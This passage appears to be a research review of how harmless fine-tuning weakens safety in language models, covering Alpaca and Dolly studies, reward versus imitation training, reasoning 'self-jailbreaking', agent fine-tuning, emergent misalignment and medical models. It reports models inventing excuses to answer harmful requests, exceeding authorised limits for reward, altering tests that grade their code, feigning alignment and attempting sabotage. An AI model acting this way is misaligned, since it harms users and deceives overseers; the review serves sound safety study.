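Qi and colleagues also tested their models on AdvBench, a public list of 520 harmful instructions, and counted every reply without a stock refusal phrase as harmful. The Llama-2 model that scored 16.1% on their own test scored 5.2% on AdvBench. Harmful replies increased after fine-tuning on both tests, but the AdvBench figure alone would make the problem look much less worrying.

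### A hundred harmless examples

Some harmless examples may weaken refusals more than others. In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) trained copies of Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 examples each and tested them on AdvBench, with GPT-3.5 as the judge. The original model complied with none of the 520 requests. Training on 100 random examples from Alpaca raised compliance to 13.0%, averaged over five runs. Training on 100 Alpaca examples that the researchers had selected as risky raised it to 71.0%, slightly more than the 65.8% they got from 100 openly harmful examples.

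Fine-tuning on the full Alpaca dataset, which includes those 100 examples, produced a rate of 34.6%, apparently because the other examples dilute the risky ones. The gap was smaller for Dolly, with 53.3% for the 100 risky examples and 44.8% for the full dataset.

Many of the risky examples were lists or arithmetic, so He et al. tested random samples of each from Alpaca. Fine-tuning on 100 list questions gave a rate of 39.4%, and fine-tuning on 100 math questions gave 56.3%. A reviewer checking such a file for dangerous content would have little reason to object to a unit conversion or a list of suggestions. The retailer's staff presumably write many numbered lists too, such as instructions for returning a sofa.

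In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for examples that were statistically unusual within the dataset they came from. They again used Llama-2-7B-Chat and the 330 requests from the 2023 study, and reported GPT-4's average grade on the scale from 1 to 5. The average was 1.18 for the original model, 1.21 after fine-tuning on 100 random examples from Dolly, 1.61 after fine-tuning on the full dataset, and 3.71 after fine-tuning on 100 of the unusual examples. Commercial moderation tools flagged far fewer of the unusual examples than of openly harmful ones, so a provider's check of the training file would be unlikely to catch them.

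When the unusual examples made up just 1% of a set of 2,000 Dolly examples, the resulting model was noticeably more harmful than one trained on random examples alone. Guan and colleagues found that training on answers of fewer than four tokens also badly weakened refusals, which is relevant to any company that trains a model to sort support tickets with one-word labels. However, a model trained this way also answers harmful requests in a word or two, so those answers are of limited use.

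Both teams searched for the worst hundred examples, which a company would not do. Random samples are a better guide to accidental loss of safety training, but the two experiments gave different results for them. He and colleagues measured rates of 13.0% for Alpaca and 8.2% for Dolly, while Guan and colleagues found almost no change. A company's file, however, is narrower than a random sample of general instructions, and all its examples may have the same format. If that format is risky, the company's results could be closer to those from the worst hundred examples, without anyone having intended it.

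*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* compares whole datasets on a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B. The model complied with 34.4% to 59.0% of harmful requests after training on Alpaca, 34.0% to 57.6% after training on Dolly, and 35.8% to 42.7% after training on Code-Alpaca, a set of programming instructions. After training on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, it complied with 0.3% in all three runs. After a run on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, it complied with 1.4%. A second judge model gave nearly the same figures.

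The range for Alpaca comes from three runs that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets chance details such as the order of the examples. If a company retrains on the same file, the new model could therefore be 25 points better or worse at refusing than the old one.

These results fit poorly with two others. In one, He and colleagues trained Llama-2 on 100 random problems from GSM8K and measured a rate of 41.0%, with a standard deviation of 17.5 points across five runs. In the other, *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B refused only 62% to 67% of harmful requests after training on MedQA, so it failed to refuse 33% to 38%. Differences in what counts as a harmful reply may explain some of the gap, because a reply that is not a refusal can still be useless to someone with bad intentions, but they probably do not explain all of it. Knowing which model and dataset a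 company used is therefore not enough to predict the loss.

### Cheaper training methods

Qi and colleagues trained every weight of Llama-2 in their main experiments. In supplementary tests they used LoRA, as most companies would, and it did not preserve safety training any better. After training on Alpaca, the harmfulness rate was 25.2% with LoRA and 16.1% with full training. But the LoRA runs used batches of 16 examples and the full training used batches of 128. Full training with batches of 16 gave 23.6%, so the batch size probably accounts for most of the difference.

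In a much larger comparison, *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion weights (Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Mistral and Gemma), each on about 20,800 general conversations. They used LoRA and three other methods that need little computing power. IA3 learns a few multipliers that strengthen or weaken signals inside the model. Prompt-tuning and P-tuning leave the inside of the model unchanged and train a short string of numbers that goes in front of the user's text. They tested the models on the 330 requests from the 2023 study, with Llama Guard 2, a model trained to recognise unsafe text, as the judge.

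Across 235 fine-tuned models, the share of safe replies fell by 2.58 points on average, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The effect varied by fine-tuning method. LoRA and IA3 mostly preserved safety or improved it a little, while prompt-tuning and especially P-tuning tended to reduce it. P-tuning made the models less safe in all 11 categories of harm.

Few people use the two worse methods, prompt-tuning and P-tuning. Taraghi and colleagues collected 49,982 configuration files from Hugging Face for models fine-tuned by training only a small number of parameters. Of these, 48,007 (96%) specified LoRA, and about 2% specified prompt-tuning or P-tuning.

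The effect also depended on the original model. Llama 3 barely changed. Gemma was the only one of the four with a statistically significant average decline in safety, and it became less safe in every category. Mistral's results were the most erratic. Its developer had released it without safety-specific training, and it gave unsafe replies to 44.8% of the requests before fine-tuning. It often became safer with LoRA or IA3, presumably because the replies in the training conversations were safer than its own.

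Taraghi and colleagues found much less damage than others did, perhaps because of the data they used and the models they excluded. Their conversations came from two collections that other researchers had already filtered for quality, and such data may teach better habits than Alpaca does. They also excluded 29 of their 264 models, ten because they failed to produce usable text and 19 because their conversation had deteriorated badly. The exclusions are sensible, since no company would release such a model, but they may also have removed some of the worst losses of safety, as Taraghi and colleagues acknowledge. They also found that the learning rate made no consistent difference, whereas Qi and colleagues found that it made a large difference in full training. Many of the runs that failed outright in the Taraghi study had used the higher rate.

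However, when the team trained a further 96 models on programming instructions with cautious settings, overall safety fell significantly compared with the originals. These models did not differ significantly in safety from matched models trained on conversations under the same settings.

### Specialist text and spoken questions

Alpaca and Dolly are general collections, but few businesses want a general assistant. *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (Paramkusham, 2026) used data closer to what a hospital, law firm or bank might have. The healthcare set had 9,502 examination and research questions. The legal and financial sets had 15,000 examples each, including contract clauses, court holdings and questions about money. The models were very small, with 1.1 to 2.6 billion weights, and were trained with a memory-saving form of LoRA.

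The test used 200 direct requests from HarmBench, another public collection, and counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a successful attack. For Gemma-2 2B, the success rate rose from 1.5% to 11.8% after the healthcare training, 4.3% after finance and 2.2% after law. For Llama 3.2 1B, it rose from 8.5% to between 10.2% and 13.3%. The average rise across these six combinations of model and training field was 3.8 percentage points. The third model, TinyLlama, had refused nothing before the training, so its rate could not rise.

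After the healthcare training, the decline in Gemma's accuracy was easier to see than the decline in its refusals. Its score on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, fell from 53.1% to 46.2%. A clinic would have good reason to care about this drop even if no patient ever asked its assistant for anything dangerous.

An earlier version of the paper reported that legal training raised Llama 3.2 1B's compliance rate from 13% to 70%. The model was still refusing, but it had started to write "can't" with a curly apostrophe, and the program that searched for refusal phrases recognised only the straight kind. Paramkusham rescored the saved replies and published a correction, in which legal training raised the rate from 8.5% to 10.2%. The revised paper still gives the old figures in a leftover second conclusion.

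Companies also fine-tune models that take audio input. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) fine-tuned Kimi-Audio 7B, Qwen2.5-Omni 7B and Audio Flamingo 3 on a quarter, half or three quarters of a collection of harmless spoken questions. They tested the models with AdvBench requests read aloud by software and used a classifier to judge the replies.

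Training on randomly chosen recordings had mostly moderate effects. Audio Flamingo 3's rate rose steadily with the amount of data, from 7.7% to between 13.9% and 24.6%, and Qwen2.5-Omni's rose from 0.2% to between 5.2% and 12.3%. Kimi-Audio's results were odd, falling from 4.6% to 2.9% with half the collection but reaching 32.7% with three quarters of it. When the researchers instead chose the quarter of the recordings that was riskiest for Kimi-Audio, its rate rose to 87.1%.

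The riskiest recordings differed between models. For Kimi-Audio, the risk came mainly from what the speakers said, while for Qwen2.5-Omni it came more from how they sounded, including the voice and the recording conditions. A company therefore could not rely on a list of safe recordings drawn up for a different model, and reviewing transcripts would not help much with Qwen2.5-Omni.

### What predicts a large loss

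The percentages in the table are the shares of harmful requests that the model answered, as each team counted them. Comparisons are safest within a row, because the teams used different tests and judges.

| Experiment | Original model | Harmless training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca, 50,000 examples | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly, 14,624 | 4.5% | 23.9% |
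| Qi and colleagues | Llama-2 7B | Alpaca, 50,000 | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama-2 7B | Dolly, 14,624 | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| He and colleagues | Llama-2 7B | Alpaca, 100 at random | 0% | 13.0% |
| He and colleagues | Llama-2 7B | Alpaca, 100 risky | 0% | 71.0% |
| Guan and colleagues | Llama-2 7B | Dolly, 100 at random | 1.18 out of 5 | 1.21 out of 5 |
| Guan and colleagues | Llama-2 7B | Dolly, 100 unusual | 1.18 out of 5 | 3.71 out of 5 |
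| Taraghi and colleagues | Four models, 7–8B | Conversations, about 20,800 | 6.1% to 44.8% | 2.6 points higher on average |
| Paramkusham | Gemma-2 2B | Healthcare, 9,502 | 1.5% | 11.8% |
| Paramkusham | Llama 3.2 1B | Law, 15,000 | 8.5% | 10.2% |
| Roh and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | Spoken questions, random half | 0.2% | 12.3% |
| Roh and colleagues | Kimi-Audio 7B | Spoken questions, random half | 4.6% | 2.9% |
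| Roh and colleagues | Kimi-Audio 7B | Spoken questions, risky quarter | 4.6% | 87.1% |

The number of examples is a poor predictor of how much safety training a model loses. A hundred examples can do more damage than 50,000, and the 15,000 legal examples did very little. The type of example matters more. The datasets that did the most damage to Llama-3.1-8B all consist of varied instructions, such as requests for poems or code, that the model simply carries out. Narrow questions with a fixed kind of answer usually did less, as with the legal data and the recent GSM8K runs. This pattern has serious exceptions and should not be treated as a rule. For example, healthcare questions of this narrow kind did the most damage to Gemma-2 2B.

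Gemma models did badly in three experiments. The 7-billion-weight Gemma declined most in the comparison by Taraghi and colleagues, and the smaller Gemma-2 had the largest rise in Paramkusham's. When He and colleagues trained four models on the same kind of random sample from Alpaca, Gemma-7B ended with the highest rate, at 34.2%. The experiments used different data and judges, which makes coincidence less likely, but they tested old versions and are weak evidence of how a current Gemma would behave.

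The test also could not have shown TinyLlama getting worse, because the model refused none of the requests before fine-tuning. Mistral was weak too, but it gave safe replies to 55% of the requests before fine-tuning, and P-tuning in particular lowered that share. Companies that start with a carefully trained model and assume it will stay safe after fine-tuning have the most at stake.

As far as anyone has tested, a model's size gives little protection. The 13-billion-weight Llama-2 complied with 28.8% of requests after fine-tuning on 100 random Alpaca examples, more than twice the rate of the 7-billion version. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) includes a rare test on somewhat larger models, each fine-tuned with LoRA for one pass through Dolly. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.300, Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.204 and Qwen2.5-32B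 scored 0.224. The margins of error are too wide to tell the two Qwen models apart. The learning rate was five times what Qi and colleagues used for LoRA, so a lower rate might have produced lower scores for all three.

Training settings are the predictor a company can most easily control. Guan and colleagues found, as Qi and colleagues had, that a higher learning rate generally meant more harmful replies, and they suggest a low rate as a simple precaution. This adds no expense, though it may reduce performance on the task.

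A rise of between two and 20 points seems a reasonable guess for the furniture retailer. Its 5,000 chats consist of open-ended customer requests and replies that try to help, so they are more like Dolly than like a mathematics test. But they are also narrower than Dolly, and a LoRA run with moderate settings is milder than much of what researchers have tried. The retailer can narrow the estimate only by testing the finished model.

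### The distance from commercial practice

Most of these models have 8 billion weights or fewer. Guan and colleagues went up to a 70-billion-weight Llama-2, but even that is far smaller than the 1.04-trillion-weight model behind Cursor's Composer 2. The small models are closer to what Decagon or Ramp would use, so the results have some relevance to business, but extending them to the largest open-weight models is guesswork.

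The public datasets are stand-ins, as Qi and colleagues acknowledge about Alpaca. They are also rather poor training material for a model that is already good. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on MT-Bench, a general test of conversation scored out of ten, fell from 8.00 to 6.68 after fine-tuning on Alpaca. A company that saw its assistant get worse at ordinary conversation would probably stop and train more gently, which might also preserve some of its refusals. But a company that measured only its own task might never notice. Real customer chats could be better or worse training material than Alpaca, and companies do not share them with outside researchers.

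The training differs too. Cursor and Harvey rewarded models for completing tasks, whereas these experiments only teach a model to imitate example answers or, in some of Taraghi and colleagues' runs, to prefer one answer to another.

Finally, the tests consist of single, mostly blunt requests to a bare model. A real product would have its own instructions and perhaps a filter, and its users might approach a dangerous subject over several messages. The results also measure how often a model answers harmful requests, so the number of harmful answers a business will produce depends on how many such requests it receives. If the retailer's assistant handles a million chats a year and one in 10,000 contains a harmful request, it receives 100 of them. If fine-tuning raises the attack success rate from 5% to 23%, the assistant gives 23 harmful answers a year instead of five. A single person who discovers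 the weakness and sends a few hundred requests in an evening would get more harmful answers than that.

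## Experiments with reasoning, agent and flawed training data

The experiments with Alpaca and Dolly are of limited use to companies that train models with rewards, or that want models to reason at length or use software tools. Research on these other kinds of training suggests that the effect on safety depends heavily on what the training rewards.

### Rewards instead of example answers

The usual algorithm for training on checkable answers is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It scores a group of the model's attempts at the same problem, then makes those above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

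*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared models that had learned mathematics or programming from rewards with two models that had learned to imitate worked solutions. All were based on Qwen2.5 models with 7 or 32 billion weights. The team sent 1,418 unsafe prompts to each model and to the version from before this training, and a classifier identified harmful replies. Training with rewards lowered the share of harmful replies by 3.2 percentage points on average, whereas imitation raised it by 24.8 points.

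The fall of 3.2 points makes the training look a little safer than it was. Much of the fall came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model that had few refusals to lose because it already gave harmful replies to 62.6% of the largest set of prompts before the training. The models that started with safety training got slightly worse on that set, with the rate rising from 14.3% to 17.1% for a 7-billion-weight model and from 9.9% to 15.7% for the 32-billion-weight one. Imitation raised the rate of the same 32-billion-weight original much further, to 27.5% in one case and 50.3% in the other.

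Cho and colleagues did not train the two imitation models themselves, and those models had learned from different data, which may explain some of the gap. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) made a better-matched comparison by training the same original models on the same tasks with each method. For imitation, a larger Llama model wrote the example answers. The table gives the gain in accuracy on the task and the average loss on five other tests, in percentage points.

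| Original model and task | Imitation: gain | Imitation: loss elsewhere | Rewards: gain | Rewards: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
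| Qwen2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Only two of the five other tests measure safety, so an average near zero could hide a modest drop in refusals offset by gains elsewhere. Still, imitation lost more in all six comparisons, often much more.

### Why rewards may do less damage

Imitation raises the probability of text somebody else wrote, which may be quite unlike anything the model would have produced, whereas training with rewards only selects among the model's own attempts. Chen and colleagues identify this as the main reason for the difference. When they trained the model to imitate its own correct answers, collected once before training, it still lost a good deal. Collecting fresh answers before each pass through the data removed most of the loss. A company that can't afford full reinforcement fine-tuning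 could use this cheaper method.

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) offers a related explanation, arguing that the statistical distance between a model's answers and the original model's determines how much it forgets. Many different models could solve a new task, and training with rewards tends to find one that stays close to the original. Chen and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between distance and forgetting (0.52), and in some of their imitation runs the model that had moved further forgot less.

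Cho and colleagues give a mathematical argument for why refusals can survive. Let p(r) be the original model's probability of taking approach r to a request, and g(r) the chance that this approach earns the reward. The ideal result of the training is

p*(r) = p(r) × exp(g(r)/β) / Z

where β sets the strength of a penalty for moving away from the original model, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a model handles some request safely 90% of the time and unsafely 10% of the time. If both approaches earn the reward equally often, the exponential terms cancel and the unsafe share stays at 10%. If only the unsafe approach earns it and β is 0.5, the unsafe share rises to 0.739 / (0.739 + 0.9), or 45%.

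Mathematics problems resemble the first case, because there is seldom an unsafe way to solve an equation. But the formula treats each request separately, while a real model uses the same weights for all of them. Training on equations can therefore change the model's answer to a question about explosives, even though no reward depended on that answer. The penalty may also matter less than in theory, since Chen and colleagues removed it and saw about the same forgetting in most of their runs.

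### Learning to reason at length

A reasoning trace is the working a model writes out before its final answer. Companies often teach a small model to reason by having it imitate traces from a stronger one. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) gave 313 plainly harmful requests to models that had learned to reason about mathematics, science or code. The original models answered fewer than 5% of the requests, while the reasoning versions answered 60% to 95%. One of the reasoning versions, s1.1, had trained on only about 1,000 examples.

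The models could usually still recognise harmful requests, and labelled 95% to 99% of them as unsafe when Yong and Bach asked for a classification. In their reasoning, they often noted that a request was illegal and then invented an excuse for answering it. For example, when asked how to steal card details from a shop, one model supposed that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences. Such excuses appeared in 20% to 60% of the successful cases, depending on the model. Yong and Bach found none of the phrases that usually introduced them, such as "maybe the user", in s1.1's training data. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) also concludes that reasoning training masks a model's safety mechanisms without removing them.

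Yong and Bach, like Cho and colleagues, found that training models to imitate reasoning traces is risky, but the two studies disagree about training with rewards. Yong and Bach tested two models that, by their account, had learned to reason through rewards alone, and these failed too. Their scoring may explain part of the disagreement, because they set the threshold for a harmful answer at 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, so even a weakly harmful answer could count. They also used different requests from Cho and colleagues and limited the models' reasoning to 500 tokens. Other teams had trained most of the models in both studies, so neither study can isolate the effect of the training method as well as Chen and colleagues did.

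### Models that carry out tasks

An agent can send emails or run code itself, so the relevant measure is whether it completes harmful tasks. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) trained five models on harmless demonstrations of web browsing or programming, then gave them harmful tasks of the same type. They tested the two hosted models, from OpenAI and Google, only on programming.

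| Original model | Harmful web tasks completed | Web tasks refused | Harmful code tasks completed | Code tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.8% → 61.9% | 31.8% → 7.9% | 43.4% → 66.1% | 15.2% → 2.6% |
| GLM-4 9B | 27.0% → 54.0% | 3.2% → 4.8% | 63.3% → 72.4% | 13.7% → 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.3% → 57.1% | 3.2% → 12.7% | 58.3% → 86.0% | 6.0% → 3.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | not tested | not tested | 30.1% → 42.0% | 40.1% → 37.0% |
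| Gemini 2.0 Flash | not tested | not tested | 50.2% → 77.8% | 19.9% → 3.2% |

Every model completed more harmful tasks after the training, but not always because it refused fewer. Qwen2.5 completed four times as many harmful web tasks, even though it refused more web tasks than before, because it had become better at using websites. Llama 3.1 stopped refusing most of the web tasks it had previously refused. Turning a chat model into an agent will probably make it somewhat more capable of harm, even if it still refuses as often as before.

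Reward training can also make a model less safe in some situations while leaving its ordinary refusals intact. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) rewarded models with 3 to 32 billion weights for answering factual questions using a search tool. On plain harmful requests, the trained models' refusal scores stayed within one point of the originals' on a 100-point scale. But when the researchers made the models start a search before they could decline, the trained models' search queries scored up to about 69% lower for safety than the originals' under the same condition. This is probably because the reward favoured queries that closely repeated the question, since those found the answer.

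An agent can also cause harm while carrying out an innocent request, for example by deleting files the user still needs when asked to free some disk space. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, studied 144 simulated tasks, most of them legitimate requests of this kind. All 19 open-weight models that Plaut tested did badly because they usually acted at the first opportunity instead of checking, so there was little safe behaviour for further training to erode.

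Plaut therefore gave four of the models, with 7 to 14 billion weights, new safety training for such tasks, and then trained them to be more helpful, using DPO and LoRA in both stages. The models kept 84% of the safety gain, measured against models trained only for helpfulness. This is encouraging for companies that fine-tune on preferences, as long as the model has already been trained to be careful with tools.

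Rewarding models for completing tasks gave a much worse result. *TAP* (Dong, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO to train three small open-weight models on harmless office tasks, some of which contained a hidden hazard that the model could discover by checking first. On one benchmark, training raised the share of episodes in which Qwen3-8B caused harm when a hazard was present from 31.2% to 86.3%. For the smaller Olmo 3, it rose from 34.4% to 86.1%. Both models also completed more of the safe tasks, so a company tracking only completion rate would have seen an improvement.

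A reward can teach an agent to act without checking first. Suppose checking first always earns 0.8 points, because the check takes extra effort. Acting without a check earns 1 point nine times out of ten and loses 0.5 points the other time, when it destroys something. Acting without a check then averages 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85 points, so training on the average reward favours it. Dong and colleagues multiplied the penalties by four and by eight, but most episodes with a hazard still ended in a violation. GRPO rescales the scores within each group of attempts, which cancels much of the increase.

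In *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026), models broke rules stated openly in their instructions. In one task, a model had to finish a set of jobs without exceeding an authorised number of calls to an outside service, but exceeding the limit let it finish more work and earn a higher reward. Only a quarter of the training tasks contained such a conflict between rule and reward. After 128 updates, Qwen3.5-4B exceeded the limit and earned a higher reward by doing so in 97.9% of attempts at this task. On 32 new tasks, a model trained with a fixed deduction from its reward for any violation finished the work without a violation 89.1% of the time, compared with 53.1% for the model trained on task reward alone.

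Both Shen and Dong et al. built tasks that reward carelessness or rule-breaking, so their figures do not estimate how often commercial training goes wrong. Their results do suggest what a company should look for in its own reward. An expert's checklist like the one behind Tenet would discourage an agent from exceeding its authority only if the checklist deducted points for doing so.

### Emergent misalignment

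Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, found that a fine-tuned model can give harmful answers to innocent questions, which they call emergent misalignment. This differs from a loss of refusals, where the model gives harmful help only when someone asks for it.

The team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't warn the user about it. As expected, the resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests. Unexpectedly, it also gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time to eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, compared with 0% for the original model. It said that AI should enslave humans, and it suggested a hitman to a user who was fed up with their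 husband. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models hardly showed the effect.

The researchers measured these rates on questions they had selected, so a customer asking about a late sofa delivery would presumably see such answers much less often. The rate rose when the researchers asked for answers as code, which made the test more like the training data. A company that tested its programming assistant only with ordinary chat questions could therefore underestimate the problem.

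As controls, Betley and colleagues trained models on secure code, on the same insecure code with a user who explicitly asked for it (for teaching purposes, for example), and on examples of complying with harmful requests. None of these produced similar behaviour. The second control is especially informative because the code was identical. The researchers infer that the model picks up the apparent intent behind the answers, which is malicious when a user is secretly given insecure code but not when the code is supplied for a lesson.

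The third control distinguishes this failure from ordinary loss of safety training. Models trained on insecure code mostly continued to refuse harmful requests, while models trained to comply with such requests did not become broadly malicious. A test that only counts refusals could therefore miss emergent misalignment.

Other researchers have reproduced the effect many times. Betley and colleagues cite replications that trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips, with misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. The models ranged from 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights and came from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. In most of these families, the larger models were more misaligned. A single LoRA add-on of rank 1, the smallest possible, was enough to produce the effect.

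Researchers still dispute the cause. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues that training on insecure code erodes the alignment the model had learned earlier. But Betley and colleagues also found the effect in a base model, which had no alignment training to erode. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises another theory, that a model can fit the data more easily and stably by becoming generally malicious than by learning one narrow bad habit. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), supporters of the rival theories have used different data, models and training methods, so their results cannot show which theory is right.

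### How a company could end up with such data

Ordinary mistakes in a company's files are unlikely to cause emergent misalignment. In one follow-up experiment that Betley and colleagues describe, at least 75% of the code examples had to be insecure before the effect appeared. A software company's archive contains vulnerabilities, but in fewer than three-quarters of its files. Most of the experiments also used deliberately incorrect text written by another model. Training on incorrect answers written by people caused broad misalignment too, but the models often became incoherent as well, which a company would probably notice.

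Consistent deception is a more plausible source than random error. Suppose the furniture retailer had told its staff to deny that customers had any right to a refund. Most of its 5,000 chats might then contain the same harmful falsehood, and a check for violent or illegal content would flag none of them. The effect of training on these chats is a guess, but they have much in common with the bad financial advice used in the replications.

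Synthetic data carries its own risk because the company may know little about the model that generated it. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) describes fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on synthetic examples of tool use and then testing whether it would leak information in a staged scenario. The original model leaked information 4.6% of the time. The rate rose to about 24% after training on examples that included harmful behaviour, and was about the same when the researchers had filtered out the harmful actions. Even examples generated as harmless from the start raised it to 15.5%. The scenario was narrow, so these rates are weak evidence of how the model would behave in other settings.

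A company can also create the problem during training, even if its initial data has no flaws. In reward hacking, a model finds a way to score well without doing the work, such as altering the test that grades its code. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) trained a model on real programming environments from Anthropic. After learning to cheat, the model also pretended to be aligned and attempted sabotage in unrelated tests. Safety training with ordinary chat prompts then corrected its behaviour in chat but not in agent tasks. Graders that a model can fool are far more common than datasets full of sabotaged code, but the researchers had deliberately given the model knowledge of how to cheat, so the experiment does not show how often a company would get the same result by accident.

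### What carries over to a very large model

The largest open-weight models in the reward experiments had 32 billion weights, compared with about a trillion in the model behind Composer 2. OpenAI and Google do not disclose the size of the hosted models that researchers fine-tuned, and those experiments used example answers instead of rewards. The evidence on size is mixed. Cho and colleagues saw little difference between models with 7 and 32 billion weights, and Yang and colleagues found the weakness in search agents at every size they tried. Emergent misalignment was generally worse in larger models.

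The advantage of rewards over imitation probably holds for models of other sizes, because it depends on the model learning from its own attempts. But it applies to only part of Cursor's training. Continued pretraining and a supervised stage came before the rewards, and these could also have weakened refusals. In a simplified simulation by Chen and colleagues, training with rewards also began to cause forgetting when the new task was far enough from what the model already did. The length of training may matter too. Yang and colleagues trained for 200 steps, whereas Harvey trained Tenet for two months.

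The experiments also differ from commercial training in the kind of reward used. Cho and colleagues studied answers that a program can mark as right or wrong, and their argument for safety depends on the reward being unrelated to harm. Harvey used an AI model to grade long pieces of legal work, where a persuasive but careless document might score well. The experiments with agents suggest that what gets rewarded matters more than whether a model learns from rewards or imitation, but the largest model that Dong and colleagues or Shen trained had 8 billion weights. A much more capable model might notice more hazards, or find more ways to earn points by ignoring them. Cursor and Harvey can run both the original model and their own version, so they could find out by giving both models the same harmful requests and the same routine tasks with a hidden hazard.

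## Comparisons of published fine-tuned models with their originals

Researchers can also study safety loss by testing models that other people have already fine-tuned and released. They send the same harmful requests to a fine-tuned model and its original, then compare the responses. The developers chose their data and settings to produce a model they meant to use or share, so these comparisons are closer to real practice than another training run on Alpaca.

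These comparisons also give the researcher much less control. The fine-tuner may not have published the data, and may have started from a different version of the original than the researcher assumes. If the fine-tuned model is less safe, the cause can be hard to find.

### Medical models

Medicine is a convenient field for such comparisons because several groups have released medical versions of well-known open-weight models. In *JMedEthicBench*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models in Japanese with harmful requests based on 67 ethical guidelines of the Japan Medical Association. Each of the 2,345 test conversations has three turns and builds from a mild question to one the model should refuse. Two judge models scored every reply from 1 (most harmful) to 10 (safest), and the researchers averaged the two scores. A score of 1 or 2 means the model completely failed to refuse.

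The 22 models included two Qwen3 models and a medical version fine-tuned from each. Qwen3-8B scored 5.60, while II-Medical-8B, the version trained by the developer Intelligent Internet, scored 4.50. Qwen3-32B scored 6.40 and its medical version 4.85. The larger model's score fell more with medical training, ending below that of the unmodified 8B model. By the third turn, both medical versions scored below 4.

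The judge models' scores are only approximate. Three people rescored 327 replies from across the 22 models, and their scores differed from the judge models' by 1.51 points on average, about the size of the losses in the two pairs. Still, the two judge models ranked the 22 models in nearly the same order, and random errors largely cancel out over thousands of replies, though a consistent bias against the medical models' writing style would not.

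The medical models in the study weren't clearly better at medicine, either. As a group, they scored lower on Japan's medical licensing examination than general models of similar size. A hospital that chose one might therefore get a less safe model with no more medical expertise.

The medical content may not have caused the loss. Intelligent Internet describes II-Medical-8B as a medical reasoning model, and Yong and Bach found that training on reasoning about mathematics, science or code can badly weaken refusals. Liu and colleagues also tested six medical models in English, and all six did worse than in Japanese. The medical models are therefore weak in both languages, but Liu and colleagues did not test the originals in English, so they could not measure how much safety was lost in that language.

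A larger set of pairs gave a more mixed result. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) put language models in charge of a simulated robot in a patient's room. The robot has 11 skills, such as moving to a place or picking up an object. The researchers gave each model 270 harmful instructions, including one to ignore an emergency alarm and one to give a patient medicine labelled for somebody else. GPT-5.4 then judged each response against the American Medical Association's ethical principles. The violation rate is the share of responses that broke at least one principle.

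Nakao and Takemoto compared 14 medical models with their general counterparts. Seven had lower violation rates than their originals, and the average fall of 3.4 percentage points across all 14 was too small to distinguish from chance. Results were more consistent within particular families. Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models all had higher violation rates than their originals, while the UltraMedical models had lower ones. Google's MedGemma was less safe than its original at 4 billion weights and safer at 27 billion. Because the 14 models come from only six families, with similar training within each family, they amount to fewer than 14 independent tests.

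UltraMedical is the exception. Nakao and Takemoto take it as a sign that medical fine-tuning can preserve safety if the developer designs it deliberately, but they didn't test which part of UltraMedical's training made the difference. Starting from Llama 3 and 3.1 may have helped. The Llama models in the study had an average violation rate of 80.7%, with none below 60%, which left far more room to improve than to get worse. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because OpenBioLLM and Meditron3 also began as Llama models and still got worse.

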